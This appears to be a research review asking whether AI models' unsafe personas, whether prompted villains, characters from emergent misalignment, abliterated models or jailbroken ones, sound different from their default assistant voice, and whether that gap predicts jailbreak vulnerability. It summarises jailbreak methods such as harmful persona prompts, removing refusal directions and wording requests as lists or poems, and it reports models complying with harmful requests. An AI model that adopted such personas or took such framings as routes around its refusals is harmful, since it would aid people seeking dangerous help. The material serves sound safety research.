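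Much of Gemini's success came from copying. Under each of two prompts, its reviews contained about 700 exact matches with sentences in the samples, compared with 58 between the customers' own reviews. One of the prompts gave detailed advice on style and told the models not to copy, but Gemini copied almost as much under that prompt. The advice made little difference to most models' distances, though Grok 4.1 Fast did noticeably worse with the advice.

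All six models remained recognisable when imitating customers' reviews. A classifier that used word frequencies identified which of the six models, or a person, had written a review 87 per cent of the time. It was trained on no reviews by the same customer and no imitations of that customer, so it must have learned habits that each model kept when imitating many different people.

The classifier's most useful features included "The", "It" and contractions such as "I've" and "don't". Several contractions appear twice in the list, probably because the classifier treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. Part of the style that survived the impersonations may therefore have been typography, which a model could easily leave unchanged while imitating someone else.

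Most of the models imitated a customer more easily when that customer's own reviews closely resembled one another, but a more unusual style did not make a customer easier to imitate. This may mean that a model can adopt an unsafe persona more fully when its prompt includes consistent examples of the character's writing. But the study included no reviews in the models' default voices, so it can't show how far each model moved from its usual style.

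### Grammar that follows the genre, and grammar that doesn't

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* helps show which kinds of grammar a model can change. It uses six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber derived in 1988 from features that tend to occur together. One, for example, runs from narrative to non-narrative writing. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns move a text towards the narrative end.

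When models continued a human text, they generally stayed close to it on this dimension. They matched it much less closely on the dimension that separates situation-dependent reference, which relies on words such as "here" and "later", from explicit reference, which spells things out with relative clauses and nominalisations. Nearly all the models were more explicit than the human writer, often by a wide margin. Most were also less conversational and more informational.

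This fits with the noun-heavy style that Reinhart and colleagues found in tuned models. The old base model davinci-002 was an exception. It matched the human texts well on explicitness, so later training is a likely source of the difference in the other models. If the same holds when a model plays a character, a model playing a pirate may use the past tense that suits a pirate's story but still explain everything as thoroughly as the Assistant would.

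The effect of tuning also depended on the genre. GPT-3.5's chat and completion versions differed mainly in fiction, at least on the conversational and narrative dimensions, and differed little in journalism and academic prose, which are closest to an assistant's usual writing. The default voice may therefore be most noticeable in a character who should sound nothing like an assistant.

ChatGPT's long system prompt, by contrast, shifted GPT-3.5's style by a similar amount in every genre. Changing the sampling temperature had no systematic effect.

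### A persona over 100 turns

A persona's style can also fade during a conversation. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, wrote system prompts for a sarcastic persona and a cold, machine-like one, and tested both alongside the default voice on DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Each model went through the same 100 scripts of 100 user messages, which covered entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. A language model then scored the resulting 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

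Because the scripts were fixed, every reply in character had a default reply to the same message. For each quality, the distance to the default is

*D* = |*Y*persona − *Y*default|

where *Y* is the judge's score. For the sarcastic persona, Reani and colleagues averaged *D* over harmfulness, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. For the cold persona, they averaged it over empathic language and human-likeness. If a sarcastic reply scored 5, 6 and 6 and the matching default reply scored 1, 2 and 1, the distance would be 13/3, or about 4.3.

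| Persona | Model | Early distance | Late distance | Fitted change over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | −2.47 |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | −2.56 |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | −0.23 |
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | −1.15 |
| Cold | GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | −0.73 |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | −0.69 |

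The fitted change is larger than the difference between the early and late figures because each figure is an average over many turns, while the fitted line runs from the first turn to the last.

DeepSeek and GPT lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of its sarcasm. The cold persona lasted better in DeepSeek and GPT, but it grew warmer in all three models. Both personas moved back towards the default more than twice as fast in finance, medicine and mental health as in entertainment. A sarcastic persona may be harder to maintain when the user describes a serious problem. Similarly, in *The Assistant Axis*, ordinary how-to questions drew a criminal persona back towards the Assistant.

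These distances measure how a judge perceived tone, so a model could become polite again without changing its contractions or function words. Some of the drift may also come from the experimental setup, since the models saw only a sliding window of each long conversation and the user's messages were written in advance and could not respond to the sarcasm. Still, measuring a persona only in its first few replies would probably overstate how far it stays from the default voice in a long conversation, so comparisons should account for turn number as well as text length.

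In a separate test, Reani and colleagues gave each model a harmful persona and sent it the same user message 100 times. Gemini complied every time, GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the persona every time, and DeepSeek's provider blocked every attempt. Gemini's sarcasm was also the most durable, so the two results may be related, but three models and one message are far too few to establish a connection.

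### Writers with several names

Human authors who write as invented authors can be compared to models playing characters, because they have far more reason than an encyclopedia's editors to change how they use common words. In the 1970s Romain Gary secretly published four novels as Émile Ajar. Tirvengadum tested both common words and choices between synonyms, and found that the first Ajar novel, *Gros-Câlin*, correlated highly with two novels Gary had published under his own name, but that the second, *La Vie devant soi*, differed in style. Tirvengadum takes this as evidence that writers can control how they use common words.

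A young boy narrates *La Vie devant soi*, so the change may reflect register as much as authorship. Still, Gary's case suggests that a new name alone may have little effect on an author's use of common words, while a narrator who speaks very differently can change it measurably. The Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa, who wrote as several invented poets, may have changed his style more. In *Reis melhor do que eu*, Skorinkin and Orekhov (2023) describe him as an exceptional case for Delta, which they otherwise consider a reasonably reliable way to attribute disputed texts.

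Models probably have less control over their style than Gary did. A short instruction can change their attitude words and overt tone, although the tone may not last, and their grammar becomes more or less narrative to suit the genre. Formality, explicit reference, stock phrases and perhaps contractions change less, even when the prompt asks for a particular person's style. The most common function words changed least, but only in a test where every persona wrote neutral encyclopedia prose. We don't yet know whether a model's use of "the" and "of" would stay the same in a character as unlike the Assistant as Gary's narrator was unlike Gary. If it did, a measure based on a short list of function words could miss an unsafe persona that would be obvious to any reader.

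## What unsafe personas sound like

Very few researchers have counted words in text written by unsafe personas. Most of the evidence comes from automated judges, features inside the models, or reading a few samples, and much of it concerns behaviour more than style.

### Villains on request

The simplest way to get an unsafe persona is to ask for a harmful character. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. A language model acting as judge looked for inconsistencies between each performance and the character's known traits, and rated the severity of each one from 1 to 5. The score for a performance was

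*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the severity ratings, *D*ₘ is the highest of them and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. A performance of four turns with two faults, rated 2 and 1, would score 5 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.6, or 3.9.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so selfishness seems to be nearly as hard for the models to play as malice. They did especially badly with deceitful and manipulative characters, often replacing subtle malevolence with what Yi and colleagues call "superficial aggression".

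Crude aggression might make a villain easy to distinguish from the default voice, since insults and exclamation marks are easy to count. But the scores measure whether the character behaved consistently. A low score could mean that the villain kept some of the Assistant's politeness, which would bring it closer to the default voice, or that the model exaggerated the menace, which would move it further away. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may play villains better.

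### Characters learned in fine-tuning

In emergent misalignment, the harmful character appears without anyone asking for it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this character inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and trained comparison models on correct answers. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned.

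To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations into a small number of active features from a large set. This one had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and researchers interpret it mainly by reading the texts that activate it most.

Wang and colleagues gave the models the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote. They ended up with ten features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the misaligned versions behave better when subtracted.

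The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the mansions they had fired at. In chat logs, it responds most to jailbreaks and to passages that users had flagged as offensive. It distinguished jailbreaks that describe a transgressive character from harmless prompts (AUC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (AUC 0.93). Six of the other nine features are related to sarcasm, mockery or understatement.

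Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes describe the unsafe persona in that thinking. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward versions of o3-mini for insecure code or bad advice. Before this training, the model's reasoning often included reminders that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona instead. These descriptions are good evidence that the model was playing a different character, but it may still write like an assistant.

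The toxic persona feature's activation had increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, and the answers to a single question were often enough to tell the two groups apart. But this result applies to whole models, not individual answers, and Wang and colleagues had selected the feature using many of the same models. The feature was also fairly inactive in versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written answers and code, some of which produced garbled and mildly malicious text, so the writing of those models had evidently changed without the toxic persona.

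The unsafe voice probably also depends on the training examples. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm and satire and led to more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice activated the feature for understatement. The main misalignment score counts absurd answers as incoherent unless they are harmful, so text selected using that score might omit some of the answers that sound least like the default voice.

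Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, which cancelled out changes caused by the field itself. In all four, training on bad answers amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and suppressed features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. However, most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment and concerned things like conversation structure.

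Steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62 per cent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. In the other three models, features chosen for their meaning made an average of only 2 to 5 per cent of answers misaligned, and randomly chosen features 0.2 per cent or less.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated 23 of the features that had caused misalignment. Some features responded to stories about villains, fan pages about fictional characters and accounts of domination or abuse. The sarcasm features responded to ironic or mocking documents on all sorts of subjects. Since the developers have not published their training data, these documents show only what kind of text may have shaped the features.

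### From features to a voice

Fictional villains usually have a recognizable way of speaking. If fine-tuning activates what a model has learned from their speech, the model may well pick up some of their phrasing. Vetter and colleagues tested some features that concern ways of speaking, and speaking style and misalignment seem to be connected inside these models. When they amplified "polite uncertainty markers" in a Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate fell from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent. Amplifying "informal expressive register" in an aligned Gemma 3 raised its rate to about 12 per cent.

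A feature measures activations, which can change without any visible change in the writing. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of GPT-4o's training answers were malicious, even though the model's misalignment score was still zero.

Feature names can also be misleading. In Gemma 2, the "sarcastic praise" feature was among the five most amplified in all three fields (medicine, law and security), although the training answers were only subtly harmful and presumably contained few jokes. The feature may be responding to the bad advice itself. Telling a patient to ignore chest pain sounds sarcastic if the reader assumes the writer knows better, even in ordinary assistant prose. Language models also wrote many of the labels. The feature labelled "informal expressive register" became more active after training on two of the fields but less active after training on the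 third.

In the few published samples, much of the default voice seems to remain. When GPT-4o is steered with the toxic persona feature, its prose becomes theatrical, but its plan for an oppressive religion still has headings, bold type, a numbered list and the phrase "Below are some key principles and components". Gemma 3 sometimes added a disclaimer that its cruel suggestions were hypothetical. Steered text probably exaggerates any change in style, because both teams turned each feature up as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to about 10 per cent.

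Text that sounds like an assistant may even be the most effective kind for making a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues tidied the human-written documents that had activated the features, added a suitable question to each, and fine-tuned models on them. Fewer than 5 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and many were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised the rate to 10.8 per cent, with little incoherence. Either the question-and-answer structure or GPT-4o-mini's phrasing could explain the increase. If it is the phrasing, a model could acquire an unsafe persona from assistant-like prose and keep writing that way.

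Some broadly misaligned answers may not come from a new persona. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on human-like misalignment, describes models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. Of their coherent answers, 5.9 per cent were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological ones. These rates are similar to some reported elsewhere after training on malicious examples. Weakened safeguards or a general loss of ability could explain the misaligned answers as well as a persona could.

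### Models without refusals

Abliteration, a common way to make an "uncensored" model, edits the weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusing. In an informal experiment in 2026, somebody had Gemma 4 31B and an abliterated copy each talk to itself for 50 turns, then used classifiers to try to tell the transcripts apart. They remarked that the copy had a similar persona to the original, but this was an anecdotal observation that the experiment didn't really test.

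When the opening message offered the models complete freedom, simple features such as message length barely separated the original's transcripts from the copy's (AUC 0.58). Counts of characters and character pairs did better (0.75), and word frequencies and text embeddings each reached about 0.9. The transcripts were easier to separate when the opening message encouraged harm, because the original raised safety concerns while the copy joined in.

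None of this contradicts the remark about persona. The general-purpose embeddings track content more than style, and the words that distinguished the two versions included topical ones such as "silicon". Over 50 turns, a small difference at the start can also lead the two versions to different subjects. The score for character counts might reflect some difference in punctuation, but character counts also depend on vocabulary.

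A more careful study, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), did find a change in wording. Original and edited versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted, in Polish, whether each of 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall in the coming week. The original models never refused this task, so any difference would be a side effect of the edit. With each prediction, the model had to write a "confession", a sentence arguing against its own decision. The next table shows how often two kinds of word appeared per 100 words in the confessions.

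| Kind of word | Gemma, original | Gemma, edited | Qwen, original | Qwen, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (such as "risk" and "doubt") | 3.68 | 2.73 | 3.46 | 1.29 |
| Concession (such as "although" and "but") | 0.79 | 2.18 | 1.29 | 2.28 |

The edited models' confessions were also 4.0 words longer in Gemma and 7.4 words longer in Qwen. The increase in concessions is interesting because words like "although" and "but" are function words.

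However, the content of the confessions also changed. The edited models predicted a rise more often, by 12 percentage points in Gemma and 7 in Qwen, and arguing against a predicted rise may take different words than arguing against a predicted fall. Fafuła also finalized the word lists only after collecting the answers, and all the edited models came from one developer. Confessions are unusual text, so the edit might have little effect on everyday answers.

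Fafuła had to discard an entire run because the edited Gemma came with an outdated prompt template that garbled its instructions. In an earlier pilot, the two models had been compressed in different ways, and the later, clean comparison overturned its main result. Anyone comparing the style of an edited model with its parent's should check that both receive exactly the same tokens.

### Whether the default voice depends on safety training

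Removing a model's refusals would be more likely to change its voice if safety training had produced that voice. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. Both continued the same human-written essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, stories and opinion pieces, and the comparison used only continuations about as long as the human-written ones. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged 98.5 per cent of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2 per cent of the base models'.

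The prompts caused part of this gap, because the post-trained models received chat instructions while the base models received plain text. When both models in three of the pairs received plain text, the post-trained model's detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher.

Anand and colleagues then looked for the style inside the models. At each layer, they averaged the activations of the two versions while they wrote. If the averages are *μ*base and *μ*post, the candidate style direction is

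*v* = (*μ*post − *μ*base) / ‖*μ*post − *μ*base‖

The double bars mean length, so *v* has a length of 1. To remove the style, they replaced each activation *x* with

*x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*

Here *x*·*v* is the amount of *x* along the style direction. The direction comes from only 25 examples, at the layer where removing it reduced Pangram's detection rate most.

On 500 new openings, the detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of eleven models. It fell by 36 points in a Mistral model and by less than 10 in the other three. In the four models where Anand and colleagues also tried random directions, no random direction lowered Pangram's rate by more than 1.6 points. The edited text tended to be plainer, more direct and less formatted, and was occasionally ungrammatical. A model judge usually preferred it to the base models' text, so most of the benefit of post-training remained.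 In many models, then, a large part of the default voice depends on one direction.

They cannot say whether this style comes from the example answers, preference learning, safety policies or formatting conventions used in post-training. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning, the stage that uses example answers, makes the most stable contribution. In the Llama-based models, removing the direction lowered Pangram's detection rate for stories by 56 points after that stage, but by no more than 1 point after later stages. Later training may instead leave the style in place but make it harder to remove. In the OLMo models, though, removing the direction after supervised fine-tuning usually raised the detection rate. Juzek and colleagues' work on overused words suggests that preference learning also contributes.

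Safety training is probably not essential to the default voice's style, since a model could learn polished, noun-heavy explanation from example answers about cookery. OpenAI has a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which was post-trained with refusals filtered out. Wang and colleagues studied its behaviour but not its style. Comparing its style with that of the ordinary GPT-4o would show how much safety training adds to the default voice.

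The geometry gives another way to test this. Suppose that removing refusals takes out a direction *r*, also of length 1. The amount of style left in an activation is

*x*·*v* − (*x*·*r*)(*r*·*v*)

If the two directions are at right angles, *r*·*v* is 0 and the edit leaves the style component unchanged. If *r*·*v* is 0.1, and an activation has 5 units along the style direction and 3 along the refusal direction, the style component falls from 5 to 4.7. Researchers could measure *r*·*v* in any open model with a known refusal direction. Even if *r*·*v* is 0, the model's voice could still change, because a change at one layer can affect later layers. Fafuła's results suggest that removing refusals does have side effects.

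### The evidence for each kind

There is even less evidence about plain compliance, in which a jailbroken model answers in its usual helpful character. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared different models' texts on health misinformation and found that some models' texts formed compact, separate clusters while others overlapped. A sensitive subject evidently doesn't make all models write alike, but the comparison included no harmless texts by the same models, so it cannot show whether the subject changed any model's style.

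| Kind of unsafe persona | Expected change from the default voice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful character requested in a prompt | Clear in tone and attitude words, smaller in grammar and common words | Moderate for harmless characters; weak for villains, because the scores measure behaviour |
| Plain compliance after a jailbreak | Little, apart from the register of instructions | Weak; mostly inferred from how these answers arise |
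| Character changed by fine-tuning | Depends on the training examples; perhaps sarcastic or grandiose, with much of the assistant's formatting intact | Strong for changes inside the models; weak for style, with only a few published samples |
| Refusals removed | Probably small; perhaps fewer words of doubt and more concessions | Weak; word counts from one task in Polish and an anecdotal remark |

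## Does distance from the default voice predict vulnerability?

The idea that a wider stylistic gap goes with greater vulnerability combines two claims. The within-model claim is that a model gives more harmful answers when the context moves it further from its default voice. The across-model claim is that models whose unsafe personas differ more from their default voices are easier to jailbreak.

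Either claim could be true without the other. For example, one model might give harmful answers 10 per cent of the time at a Delta of 0.5 and 20 per cent at 1.0, while a second model, with more safety training, gives them 2 per cent of the time at 1.5 and 6 per cent at 2.0. Harm would then rise with distance within each model, but the model with the more distant persona would be safer.

### Distance inside the model

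Most of the evidence for the within-model claim comes from *The Assistant Axis*, in which Christina Lu and her colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers per role. They used a judge model to select the answers in which the model being studied played the role, then averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers. To get each model's default activations, they asked the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

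The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

*v* = *μ*default − *μ*roles

Here *μ*default is the average activation in the default answers, and *μ*roles is the average over all the roles the model fully played. If *v* is scaled to a length of 1, the position of any other answer is *x*·*v*, where *x* is its average activation. A high value means the model is close to its default character.

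The axis also roughly matches the main way the roles differ. When Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the roles, the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer of every model. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default Assistant was next to the consultants, almost at the edge.

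### Harmful answers after a change of role

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether distance predicts harm. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 role prompts and one of ten questions unrelated to the role, which made 2,750 openings. They recorded where the model's answer fell on the axis. In the second turn, they followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, about 1.2 million combinations, and calculated how often each opening led to a harmful answer.

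Openings further from the Assistant led to more harmful answers, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harm (the square of the correlation).

One such source is the kind of character the model adopts. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default character but gives little information about which character it has adopted. The toxic persona feature, by contrast, responds to a particular kind of character.

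Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the default character makes harmful traits possible but doesn't guarantee them. If they are right, a single correlation is a poor summary of how distance relates to vulnerability, because harm is unlikely at short distances but hard to predict at long ones.

The test also can't show that distance causes harm. The role prompt was presumably still in the conversation when the harmful question arrived, so an instruction to be a demon could have produced both the distance and the harmful answers. But the correlation may understate the connection. In longer conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, so the harmful question may have moved the model after the researchers measured it.

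### Moving the model along the axis

Steering provides better evidence about causes, because it changes the activations while leaving the prompt alone. Lu and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona and a harmful question. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent without the persona. Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced the harmful answers, and the models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Steering away from the Assistant increased harm only slightly, perhaps because the rates were already high, and strong steering made the answers worse.

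Constant steering also affects answers that need no correction. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues tested on Qwen and Llama, intervenes only when the model drifts too far. It replaces each activation *x* with

*x* − *v* · min(*x*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

where *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 10 and the activation is at 6, the formula adds 4 units in the direction of the Assistant. If the activation is at 12, nothing changes. They set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-play and default answers, which is close to the Assistant's average, and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

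Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, with almost no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that distance on the axis contributes to harm under this kind of jailbreak. But some of the remaining harmful answers may require little movement away from the Assistant, or may involve directions or layers that the cap didn't cover.

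In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) later reproduced the effect of steering in nine languages. They gave Qwen3-32B a harmful character to play and 315 harmful requests in each language. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51.1 per cent of the requests. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 22.9 per cent, and steering away raised it to 57.7 per cent.

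Yoo and colleagues also found that the model's default state was further from the English Assistant in languages with less text on the web (the rank correlation between position and share of web pages was 0.83). Models tend to be less safe in those languages, which fits the within-model claim. But a shortage of safety training in those languages could explain both the greater distance and the lower safety.

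### Internal distance and visible style

All these results concern activations. None of the experiments tested whether a distance between texts, such as Delta, predicts harm, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would give the same result.

In ordinary assistant conversations, the components that distinguish the roles explained only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variation in a model's activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers. Much of the grammatical information that Delta depends on may therefore lie outside the space that contains the axis.

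Strong enough steering does change style. Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose, even when playing people in serious professions. Llama, as a researcher, called itself "a weaver of threads, a seeker of truth". Qwen more often invented a human biography first, such as that of an economist born in São Paulo. Delta would very likely detect prose like Llama's. But steering in that direction added little harm to the jailbreaks, so the most noticeable change in style is not obviously the most dangerous.

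In one conversation, Qwen played a criminal information broker who helped with insider trading. With capping, Qwen still took on the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. If its replies still sounded like a broker's, a measure of style might place them far from the default voice even though they had become safe.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found a mismatch in the other direction. They took snapshots of long coding sessions and asked models unrelated questions at each point, such as what their favourite programming language was. In a fresh conversation, a model might say that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might choose Python. A judge model scored how assistant-like the answers were. Steering Qwen3-32B back towards the Assistant end of the axis changed its internal position, but its answers did not regain their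 usual manner.

### Why the relationship between models could go either way

The across-model claim requires different reasoning, because models differ in training as well as personas. A very distinct unsafe persona might mean that safety training changed the Assistant but left other characters intact. Pre-training data includes many villains, and a model that can still play one fluently may have kept the villain's tendency to do harm. If so, an attacker would only have to get the model into that character, and a wider gap would mean greater vulnerability.

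Distance could instead make a model harder to attack. If its harmful characters are far from the Assistant, an attack has to move the model a long way, and ordinary requests may move it back toward the Assistant. Only unusually strong attacks would succeed, and the few harmful answers they produced would sound very unlike the default voice. The most robust models would then show the largest difference in style between harmful and default answers.

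A narrow gap is just as hard to interpret. The model may simply comply with harmful requests in its default voice, which would produce a very high attack success rate. Or it may keep the Assistant's caution as well as its phrasing in every role, so that even its villains give harmless advice. A sample containing both kinds of model might show no correlation between distance and attack success, even though distance was informative about each model.

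The size of the gap also depends on the kind of attack, so "the distance of a model's unsafe persona" has no single value.

### Predicting vulnerability from ordinary answers

No study seems to have compared models on how far their unsafe personas are from their default voices. The closest evidence comes from Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, who tested whether models that answer alike are also alike in vulnerability. They sent the same requests to 79 models and converted each answer into an embedding. If *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* are two models' average embeddings for request *j*, the distance between the models over *m* requests is

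*D* = √[(1/*m*) Σ ‖*aⱼ* − *bⱼ*‖²]

They used these distances to place the models on a map, then predicted a new model's attack success rate from its position. With answers to only five requests, the map identified the most vulnerable quarter of the models better than counting how many of the five attacks had succeeded. The map scored 0.67 and the count scored 0.59, on a measure where guessing would score about 0.25 and perfect identification 1.

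Responses to harmless requests predicted vulnerability about as well as responses to a typical category of harmful ones. Refusals are a simpler explanation for this than a link between a model's ordinary voice and its vulnerability. In a related test, 23 of the models answered only about 70 per cent of 100 harmless requests. A model that refuses harmless requests will probably refuse harmful ones too, and a general-purpose embedding can easily detect a refusal. Repeating the analysis with a style embedding, after removing the refusals, would show whether style helps predict vulnerability.

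Helm and colleagues also applied the method to a small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts. Its attack success rate ranged from 22 to 80 per cent depending on the prompt, and prompts near each other on the map again had similar rates. This comparison holds the model's size and training constant. But it doesn't show that vulnerability rises with distance from the default, because the vulnerable prompts could all lie in one region that is no further from the default than a region of safe prompts.

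The across-model claim requires that models differ in how easily their writing style changes, and other studies show that they do. In the main comparison by Ding and colleagues, 17 of 23 models became noticeably less assistant-like after a real coding session than after meaningless text of the same length. Among models tested at every point in the session, the average change on a scale of 0 to 3 ranged from a drop of 0.83 to a rise of 0.15. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning explained the differences. The absolute figures are less reliable, because in a larger analysis some judges found an average shift away from the assistant's manner and others found a shift towards it.

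Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Claude Haiku pulled its partners towards its own way of arguing and changed relatively little itself, whereas GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Neither study measured harmful answers. A next step would be to test whether the models that change most easily in these harmless settings are also the easiest to jailbreak.

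### The style of the request

Research on style and jailbreaks usually concerns the style of the user's request. The largest such study, *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025), examined wording that specifies the form of an answer, such as "create a list of". It compared 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks with versions that kept only the harmful subject. The attack success rate was higher with the extra wording in 32 of 36 models.

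The increase tended to be larger in models that gave more attention to the wording about form than to the harmful subject, with a rank correlation of 0.456. Attention here means the weight a model gives to each token when it processes the others. The increase had no significant correlation with a model's size or release date.

Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples that asked for lists or poems. The model became more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially those that asked for the same form as the training examples. Safety examples prevented this best when they also asked for that form. In a larger experiment with 10,000 poem requests, the attack success rate for harmful poem requests rose by 39 percentage points without safety examples and by 17 points with ordinary safety examples. When the 50 safety examples also asked for poems, the rate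 fell by 1.5 points.

Refusals can therefore be tied to the kinds of request on which a model learned them, which makes it more plausible that safety training could miss a persona that users address in an unfamiliar way. But the style of a request is a separate variable from the style of the answer. A request for a list produces a list, a format the Assistant often uses, so the wording could make an attack more successful while keeping the answer close to the default voice. A request for a poem moves the answer far from everyday explanations, but this is a change of register and need not involve a new persona.

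In *Say It Differently* (2025), GPT-4.1 rewrote requests in a neutral style before another model received them. The attack success rate fell substantially, which is evidence that the style of a request affects whether an attack succeeds. The style of the successful answers can't be inferred from this result. Models echo their prompts, so an attack written in an unusual style might succeed because of that style and also receive an unusual answer. The answer's distance from the default voice would then correlate with attack success even if the answer's style had nothing to do with the model's vulnerability.

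### What a direct test would need

To test the across-model claim directly, researchers could measure the gap between the default voice and an unsafe persona in, say, 20 models, using the same requests and the same amount of text for each. They would express each gap relative to that model's noise floor and a common ceiling, then correlate the gaps with attack success rates on a separate set of harmful requests.

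Twenty models is a small sample. To test a correlation *r* among *n* models, researchers calculate

*t* = *r* √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With 20 models, *r* must exceed about 0.44 (*t* = 2.10) to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. An *r* of 0.44 would still be a very imprecise estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.74.

If the true correlation were 0.45, in the middle of the range that Lu and colleagues found within models, a study of 20 models would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 37 models, or about 85 if the true correlation were 0.3. A null result from 20 models would therefore be strong evidence only against a correlation of about 0.6 or more.

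Measurement error lowers the observed correlation. If only 80 per cent of the variation in each measure is real, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.4 on average, which is below the threshold. Models from the same developer also share much of their training, so 20 models from five companies provide less information than 20 unrelated ones.

Several other differences between models could create a correlation or hide one. Larger models may be better at playing distinctive villains, and they may also have had more safety training. Safety training could affect the default voice and the attack success rate separately. Adjusting for model size, amount of safety training and release date would help, but with 20 models it would raise the correlation needed for statistical significance from 0.44 to about 0.48. Developers also rarely publish enough about their safety training for anyone to measure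 it well.

The choice of attack also affects the comparison. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the strongest attack differed from model to model, and that the newest of its three models was the least robust to the attacks used on all three. Using the same attack on every model would make the comparison consistent, but the result might apply only to that attack. If each model were tested with the attack that works best on it, the comparison would be between different kinds of persona.

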